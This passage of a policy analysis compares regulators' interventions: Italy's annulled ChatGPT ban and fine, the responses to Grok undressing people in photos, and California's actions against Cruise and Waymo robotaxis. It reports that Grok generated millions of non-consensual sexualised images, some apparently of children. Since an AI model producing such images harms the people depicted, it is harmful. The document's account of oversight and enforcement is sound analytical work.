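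OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. The Garante announced the reinstatement the same day, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The service had been unavailable for 28 days, counting from 31 March, when the ban took effect. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time.

The Garante accepted an incomplete solution. ChatGPT still produced false statements about people, and in 2024 the authority said the problem was far from resolved. Some of the age checks were also approximate. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, too large to reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

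### The fine

The Garante imposed the fine on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the ban, and announced it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023.

The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for three linked breaches. OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it started. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not explain how OpenAI used non-users' data. It also had no system for checking ages. Another €5.68 million was for the information campaign, which the Garante considered inadequate. The last €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the data leak.

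The leak that started the case therefore accounted for only about 2% of the fine. It affected at most 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and notified the Irish authority within 72 hours. The company said it had expected the Irish authority to pass the information on.

An authority can impose a fine under the GDPR only if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not foreseen its success. The Garante treated this as evidence of negligence, because a company must comply before it processes people's data, whether or not the product becomes popular. It reduced the fine to reflect the changes OpenAI had made since the ban, but also ordered a new six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

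### What the court in Rome decided

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a new campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on the condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision.

The ruling depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act within its own territory. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

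The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches already over by then. It had sent Ireland only the complaint about false information, which it regarded as a continuing breach. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected the distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, pending cases should move to the new lead authority if there is no final decision. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, and the court took this to mean that it could also cover finished ones. The court added that an authority's competence should not depend on how long a breach lasted, because judges would then have to examine the substance of a case before knowing who was entitled to decide it.

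The court upheld this first ground and did not examine the other nine. It did not decide whether OpenAI's legal basis, privacy notices or age checks had been adequate, or whether €15 million was too much, and it did not review the emergency order of 2023. Under the court's criterion, a final decision before 15 February 2024 would have avoided this objection, which suggests that the Garante lost the case because of delay. The authority had taken ten months after the ban to open formal proceedings.

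The day after the ruling, the Garante had not yet received the court's reasoning and could not say whether it would appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the full reasoning became public on 28 May. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), published on 17 June, mentions no appeal.

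### Who can act now

ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, gives reasons to doubt that it can. Ireland's competence comes from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which did not exist when most of the alleged breaches took place, and the court did not explain how Ireland could acquire competence over conduct that had already ended. If the critique is right, no authority can now punish that conduct, and other companies could escape a pending fine by opening an EU office in time. OpenAI founded its subsidiary six days before the ban, so there is little sign that it did so to escape a fine.

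A case against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, could test this point. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel because it has no EU establishment. The Garante acted against it on 30 January 2025, again urgently and with immediate effect, but this time it made the limitation on processing "definitive" (D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*). DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it, although the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. On the critics' reading of the Rome ruling, if DeepSeek opened a recognised office in Ireland a month before one of the authorities fined it, that fine and all the other pending ones would be invalid.

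This problem affects emergency powers less. The Rome court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any authority concerned adopt provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another authority has the lead. These measures can last up to three months, so a 28-day ban like the one on ChatGPT would be short enough, but the national authority would normally have to leave any fine to the lead authority.

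### What the ban achieved

The ban led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The fine changed very little, because OpenAI had already made most of the improvements the Garante wanted and the court suspended the rest. The fine can also no longer deter other companies or establish what the law requires. As of March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

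Cross-Border Data Forum's claim that OpenAI would not have made its changes voluntarily is probably too strong. By OpenAI's account, users could already opt out of training through an online form in February 2023, and the company updated its privacy policy two weeks before the ban. But OpenAI also told the Garante that the law did not require age verification, so it is unlikely that the company would have introduced age checks so soon without the order.

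The timing of OpenAI's compliance also suggests that the ban gave the Garante leverage. OpenAI reported meeting all seven conditions for reinstatement two days early, but the campaign, which was due after the service returned, led to a dispute and accounted for more than a third of the fine. Age verification is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI submitted its plan on time and chose Yoti by the end of September.

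The leverage a ban gives a regulator depends on how much the company wants the market. OpenAI negotiated, but DeepSeek was still banned in March 2026, more than a year after the order. The ban protects Italians' data from DeepSeek but has not made the chatbot safer for people elsewhere.

### Acting first and hearing later

The most serious objection to the order was that the president had acted alone without explaining why the matter was supposedly too urgent to convene the board. Carlo Blengino raised it three days later in a legal comment quoted by Benedetto (2023). By the date of the order, ChatGPT had been available for four months, and OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days earlier.

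OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April and did so two days later, so hearing the company first might have delayed a ban by only about a week. This strengthens the objection, because the ban has to be justified by the harm it prevented in that week, not by everything that was wrong with ChatGPT. At a hearing, the Garante could also have seen the draft on legal basis, and it might have issued a narrower order requiring an age check while the service stayed online.

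The Garante's defenders can reply that OpenAI may have entered talks so quickly only because the service was down. The facts about age and privacy notices were visible on the website, and OpenAI could hardly have disputed them. The order was also temporary, the board reviewed it within nine days, and OpenAI could challenge it in court. In Diffchecker's translation, the *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* justifies covering everyone in Italy partly on the ground that OpenAI had no way of telling which users were children.

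This is a good defence of a short ban, but it does not excuse the missing explanation. If the president believed children were at risk every day, the order could have included a paragraph with that reason, and a court could have reviewed it.

Ireland has used a procedure in which a judge decides from the start whether a case is urgent. In August 2024 its data protection authority urgently applied to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. This took longer than an order signed by one official, but it produced a lasting result without the authority imposing a ban on its own.

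## Grok's sexualised images: many regulators acting at different speeds

A single authority imposed Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but at least seven responded when the chatbot Grok began undressing people in photographs at the end of December 2025. These authorities acted under different laws and at very different speeds. Indonesia blocked Grok within two weeks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation two days after that block and had still not reached a provisional view in October 2026.

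Elon Musk's company xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, develops Grok. Musk's social network X is an operator because it lets users ask the @grok account for an image or press a button to edit a picture someone else has posted. Grok also has its own website and app, which some of the laws in this case did not cover.

### From the new feature to the first restrictions

Musk announced the editing feature on or around 29 December, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgement* (2026). The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of images from 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then told Grok to undress real women and children. The results appeared publicly on X, so anyone could detect the problem without special powers.

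xAI says it strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children on about 4 January. Ofcom contacted X the next day and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, as Ofcom (2026) announced when it opened its investigation. On 8 or 9 January, X and xAI limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January.

Late on 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation that day, and he later sent a cease-and-desist letter, which demands that a company stop but is not binding like a court order. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that free users could still reach the editing tool the next morning, and that a free account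 in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. xAI's lawyers later wrote that stricter safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January.

| Authority | Main early step | Days after 29 December | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Contacted X, 5 January | 7 | Investigation on day 14; no provisional view by day 289 |
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | 12 | Access restored on conditions about 22 days later |
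| Malaysia | Block, 11 January | 13 | Access restored after nearly two weeks |
| California | Investigation, 14 January | 16 | Cease-and-desist letter |
| Philippines | Preparing a block, 15 January | 17 | Officials hoped to impose it within the week |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | 28 | Still open on day 339 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation, 3 February | 36 | Covers xAI as well as X |
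| Amsterdam District Court | Injunction, 26 March | 87 | Daily penalties for disobedience |

### How many images there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, estimated that Grok made and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,338 that appeared to depict children. CCDH extrapolated both figures from a sample. According to The Decoder, about 65% of all the images were sexualised, which implies that Grok posted roughly 4.6 million in total.

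The images that appeared to show children would then be about 0.5% of the total, or about 100 pictures in a random sample of 20,000. With so few pictures, chance alone could shift the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. The estimate also depends on judging from a picture whether someone is under 18.

The Decoder also reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, a figure it attributes to The New York Times and CCDH without describing a sampling method. The two estimates are compatible, because the smaller one covers fewer days and only women. Neither is a count of illegal images, since some may show invented people or people who had agreed. CCDH's estimate also leaves out images that users made privately. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents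 an estimate as a minimum and treats images that appear sexualised as if they had been legally found to be abuse.

### Why the blocks needed little proof

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without having to show that X or xAI had broken a rule. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that an Indonesian official cited initial findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from real photos of Indonesians. Malaysia's regulator had already sent both companies notices demanding stronger safeguards. It cited "repeated misuse" and called its block a "preventive and proportionate measure" while legal processes continued.

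Both blocks were overrides, and they were easy to justify by the threshold formula from the first section. The harm was plainly continuing, so its probability was close to 1, and the main question was how much a block would disrupt users. It cut off every use of Grok, including the harmless ones. An order to switch off only image editing would have disrupted users less, but it would have needed the company's cooperation, whereas a government can have internet providers block a whole service without it.

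The governments also asked for little proof before lifting the blocks. Malaysia restored access after the platform confirmed additional safety measures, which the regulator did not describe. Indonesia restored access around 1 February, after X submitted a written commitment, according to the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The Indonesian ministry made access conditional and promised to keep verifying X's measures, which was sensible because a company's written promise is weak evidence that its filters work.

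### Why Ofcom has to hear X first

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom has to decide whether X took appropriate steps to assess the risk of illegal content, keep it from people in the UK and remove it quickly. A platform can take appropriate steps and still miss some illegal images, so their presence on X is not enough to decide the case. Ofcom therefore needs X's internal records, and it began sending legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case.

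If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional decision with its evidence and let X respond in full before making a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said that such investigations typically take months and that a fair process makes decisions "stick". The Garante's annulled fine against OpenAI is an example of what a regulator can lose by getting the procedure wrong.

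To get a site blocked, Ofcom must ask a court to order internet providers to block it, and it can do so only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. The order can be interim. Ofcom reserves such requests for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. In a case about a suicide forum, it planned to go to court only after giving the forum time to respond to a provisional decision. X's announcement on 14 January probably made a request harder to justify, since X could argue that the breach had ended.

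The Act also has a gap, because it covers only services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. If someone makes an illegal image on X, Ofcom can investigate how X handled the risk. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, even though the image might be identical.

### What Ofcom had found by October

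On 14 October, 275 days after opening the case, Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional view against X. While gathering evidence, it had also found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could, in certain circumstances, see pornography meant to be behind an age check. Ofcom reported that X had since fixed this. Ofcom therefore narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, though it is still monitoring the age checks.

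SpaceXAI also changed the standalone service. It stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with Grok's image tools, and stopped its companion chatbots, such as "Ani", from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom had some legal power over the part of the service these changes affected, because the Act requires services that publish pornography to check ages. In February, Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over that requirement.

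Ofcom also planned to test X and Grok itself. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists a "behavioural audit" by Ofcom for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. The October update gave no results from the audit. Publishing them would have shown whether the January restrictions worked, without Ofcom having to decide whether X had broken the law.

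### The European Commission's investigation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The European Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether X sent it a special risk report before adding functions that critically affected the platform's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

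The Commission approached Grok through X because it had no direct leverage over Grok as an AI system, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. The charge that X didn't send a special report before launching the feature should be fairly easy to test. heise online reports that X carried out no such assessment. It is much harder to judge whether X reduced the risks well enough.

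The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments", as quoted in Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. X had already announced restrictions, which weakened the case for interim measures as long as the restrictions worked. The Commission must let X respond to its preliminary findings before it can find a breach. It has set no public deadline.

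An earlier case suggests how long the Commission's Grok investigation may take. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come around January 2028. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting breaches that led to the 2025 fine.

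Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It has made 20 preliminary findings of breaches under the DSA but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it aims to improve services, not to fine companies on principle. This is a reasonable defence of slow fines, but a less convincing reason for not saying whether X filed the special risk report.

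### The Dutch order and its penalties

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, obtained a binding order before either regulator had reached a preliminary finding. It applied for urgent relief against xAI and two X companies on 19 February, and the Amsterdam court ruled 35 days later, after hearing both sides.

On 6 March the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people. On 9 March they wrote to Offlimits about its claim that people could still misuse Grok. The same day, Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man and got back a video of him undressing, without any check that he had consented. xAI replied that Grok on X refused the same prompts when the company tried them. The judge did not consider this enough, partly because the companies had also argued that no safeguard could be 100% effective.

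The court asked whether there was reasonable doubt that the safeguards worked. The ban on images that undress real people rested on the GDPR, because such images use the victim's personal data, and the ban on child sexual abuse material rested on ordinary Dutch tort law. The companies argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so the court could order it to act without deciding who was liable. In July, xAI itself sued a user, a South Carolina man who allegedly made child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

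Each of the three companies must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to a limit of €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days. The penalties are for future breaches, so the companies owe nothing for the images of January. The ban on undressing protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies everywhere in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives.

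The court's speed shows that hearing a company before acting against it doesn't have to take long. The judge only had to decide whether Grok was probably still able to produce unlawful images, and a single video was strong evidence that it was. Ofcom and the Commission have to assess how X managed its risks over a longer period.

A court that applied the Dutch test to every image generator could end up banning features that are well protected. Probably no filter stops every attempt, so a determined tester can nearly always create some doubt. The test was easier to defend here because Grok had recently produced such images on an enormous scale and the companies were claiming near certainty.

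### Whether Europe needed a new law

Vergnolle argues that Europe should enforce its existing law more vigorously before adding to it. None of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the DSA assessed Grok. If platforms can choose which services to assess, they can leave out the riskiest. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

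The reports also treated child protection mainly as checking ages and keeping minors off the platform, which does little for a child whose photo somebody else uploads. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The Dutch ruling supports part of this argument, since the court did not need a law about AI to reach it. But the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so small websites that sell only fake nudes don't have to file risk reports. Even for X, a complete risk report would not by itself have prevented the feature's launch.

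The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, an amendment to the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, so he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* that removing an image after the harm is done is not nearly enough.

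The ban's main advantage is that it applies to developers of any size, whether or not an image appears on a large platform. It would cover Grok's own app as well as X. Proving a violation should be simple for a site that exists only to undress people, but it will be harder for a general chatbot. Entrevue reports that the ban also covers services without sufficient protection against misuse, so regulators will again have to judge whether safeguards were good enough.

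The ban's wording may also not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. It refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and a fake picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither. The Dutch order does cover sexual images of people who are only partially undressed. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

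Early enforcement gives Vergnolle's argument some support. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day's figure can't show whether the ban will work, but a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover won't deter a website if nobody in its country can impose it.

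The Commission is already using the two laws together. That same day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta under the DSA what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban makes the apps illegal, and the DSA lets the Commission regulate the app stores and search engines where people find them. For small sites outside Europe, working through these companies may achieve more than fining the owner.

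### Which pressure changed what

The filter changes of 4 January came a day before Ofcom first contacted X, so Ofcom can't have caused them. Public anger is a likelier explanation, though Malaysia also sent its notices sometime in January. The restriction to paying users came within a day of Ofcom's deadline, but a worldwide backlash was also under way.

By 14 January X faced two national blocks, an Ofcom investigation, the threat of a British court order and California's new inquiry. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credits regulators with forcing the change and notes that Musk had at first laughed off the trend. xAI said it would block such images in places where they were illegal, which suggests legal risk mattered. But it is unclear from the announcement which country's law worried the company most, and advertisers or app stores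 may also have pressed it privately.

The blocks are more clearly connected to X's written commitment to Indonesia, since the ministry restored access because of it. It is less clear whether that commitment led to any new safeguard, because xAI says it introduced its worldwide restrictions on 20 January, nearly two weeks before Indonesia lifted its block.

Of the regulators, Ofcom has the best evidence that it influenced the companies. It found a specific fault in X's age checks, which X fixed, and several of the later changes to Grok apply only to UK users. This account comes from Ofcom, which has an interest in taking credit, but a company would have little reason to restrict pornography only for British users unless it was concerned about British law.

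The effects of the Dutch order and the Commission's investigation are much harder to identify. The Dutch court required the companies to confirm in writing how they had complied, and those letters would show what the companies changed after 26 March. Because xAI sets some of its restrictions by country, researchers could also send Grok the same prompts on the same day from Jakarta, London, Amsterdam and a country that took no action. If Grok refused only where an authority had intervened, that would be good evidence that the intervention mattered.

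## Driverless cars in California: restricting part of a permit

A driverless taxi company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its cars can carry paying passengers, so the DMV can stop the cars by suspending the permit. It did this to Cruise in October 2023. In November 2026 it used a newer and narrower power against Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep working on city streets. Cruise and Waymo each developed their own driving software and ran their own taxis, so each was both developer and operator. (California's rules call such a company the "manufacturer".)

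### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the collision. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant to show the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. A connection problem would not explain why staff who knew about the dragging did not mention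 it.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

The fines came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving NHTSA a false report. The suspension almost certainly hurt Cruise more, because it halted the driverless business. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and Cruise never regained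 its driverless permits.

The DMV had tried a milder measure about six weeks before the collision with the pedestrian. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The rules at the time gave the DMV few other options. The marked-up text of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* shows that they provided for suspending or revoking a deployment permit, but not for restricting one. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned about this problem, where a regulator's power is so drastic that the regulator can rarely justify using it.

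### The new tools

On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that added several milder measures. The emergency tools and the police notices have applied since 1 July.

A fire officer who wants to keep robotaxis away from a burning building can send each company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area by address, junction or coordinates. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The limit applies to sending the instruction, so a car stuck behind fire engines may stay much longer. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company whose cars stay in or enter the area may face a restriction or suspension. Officials must tell the company in advance that they want to use the system, and the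 company then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information, so a fire service that first asks during an emergency may be too late.

Companies must also staff an emergency phone line whenever their cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link that reaches remote staff within the same time. Those staff must know what is happening around the car and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs.

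The DMV's summary of the rules lists access to manual override systems for first responders, but the provision itself does not require companies to install them. If a car has an override system, the company must let police and firefighters use it and must train them. For a car without one, a firefighter has to depend on somebody in a remote control room.

Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The notice carries no fine, so it mainly helps the DMV detect violations. It gives the DMV a record of the time, place and alleged violation from someone outside the company, and the DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

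The DMV can also restrict part of a permit. It can limit how many cars operate, where, on what types of road, in what weather and at what hours, or require a trained person in the car. The DMV's summary also mentions speed limits, which the regulation does not list, but the regulation's list is not exhaustive.

These tools might not have exposed what Cruise left out. A car must store its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the rule sets no minimum for data recorded afterward, and the dragging happened after the impact. The DMV can request later footage, but only if it knows there is a reason to ask.

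### The legal tests

The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit with 30 days' written notice if it has good cause to find an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington notes that the rules do not define this phrase and that the DMV has wide discretion. Covington also reports that the Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the rules in court.

The DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition that presents a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur unless the company restricts or stops operations before an investigation can be completed. The DMV doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt or that the company was at fault. The definition resembles the intervention threshold from the first section, but it leaves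 out the harm of intervening needlessly.

The earlier rules let the DMV act at once if it found the cars "not safe for the public's operation". The new test is narrower, because it requires that a severe injury be likely and that the danger be too urgent to wait for an investigation. But the DMV can also act immediately on other grounds, without such a finding, including misrepresented safety information and an open federal recall of the driving software.

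A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime. The hearing gives the company a chance to have an error corrected, but it is hardly an independent review, because the hearing officer is either the DMV's director or a DMV staff member the director appoints.

### Waymo's incursions in the spring

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars then repeatedly drove into roadworks. The spring incidents in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn ones come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes a later federal filing.

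| Date (2026) | Incidents | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Passed ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 cars | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | DMV order on 11 November |
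| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes | DMV order on 11 November |

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described an incident in May. He saw construction signs and lights, the car sped up, and he told his fiancée they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area.

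Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. With the second fault, a car might detect a row of cones but still drive through it to avoid a slow lorry.

No regulator publicly ordered the May pause. It covered all four areas where Waymo then offered freeway rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) notes that Waymo announced it a day after suspending all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods.

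### A recall without returning the cars

In American law, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, together with a plan to fix it. Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those that could drive on freeways without a human. Waymo's notification is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo owned all the cars and could send them new software, so nobody had to bring one in. It began sending the update on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it.

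The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered one. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. News reports date the return to July, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts it late in the month. The earlier date may refer to a limited restart.

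A software recall can reach every car in two weeks, which almost never happens when owners have to visit a garage, but the fix may not work. By November Waymo's cars were driving into closed lanes again. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses, and NHTSA is now investigating whether that update also failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

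A company that can fix its cars remotely could do so without telling anyone. Calling the update a recall is useful largely because it creates a public record. Waymo's filing gives the dates of the incidents, the dates of its internal meetings and its own explanation of the fault, and California requires the company to send the DMV a copy the same day.

This record can come late. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped at an officer's hand signal, could no longer detect the officer, started moving again and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies reports that Waymo started updating its cars in mid-September. Waymo finished the updates on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash.

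### The order of 11 November

The DMV cited two recent incidents. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places both in the following week. The federal filing lists three incidents on 9 November, which may be the three cars near Burlingame. The DMV therefore acted within about a week of the first incident, and possibly within two days.

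Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reports that the highway patrol officers saw the second incident themselves and that a video of it spread online. Unlike in the Cruise case, the evidence did not depend on what the company chose to show.

The order took effect on 11 November and covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones where workers and equipment were present. It stressed that the incursions had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

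The order became public only on 17 November. If the DMV served it on the 11th, Waymo's five days to request a hearing had already run out. Six days is hard to justify for a finding of imminent danger, because road crews and passengers had an obvious interest in knowing about it. Giving a company a day or two to understand an order before announcing it may be reasonable.

Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but the cars there posed much the same risk. It is unclear whether Waymo stopped freeway rides in those states before 17 November.

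In the spring, Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day of a cluster of incidents. In the autumn, incidents continued for nearly six weeks, and Waymo announced no such pause until the DMV had acted. The autumn incidents may have been harder to recognise as a pattern, since most did not happen on a single night. But Waymo had already told NHTSA that it had fixed this defect in its software, so even a few new cases were strong evidence that the fix was inadequate.

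### What Waymo must show to return

Before Waymo can resume driverless freeway rides in California, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The regulation requires the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies, but sets no deadline for that decision. The DMV's stated conditions also don't specify a standard that the evidence must meet.

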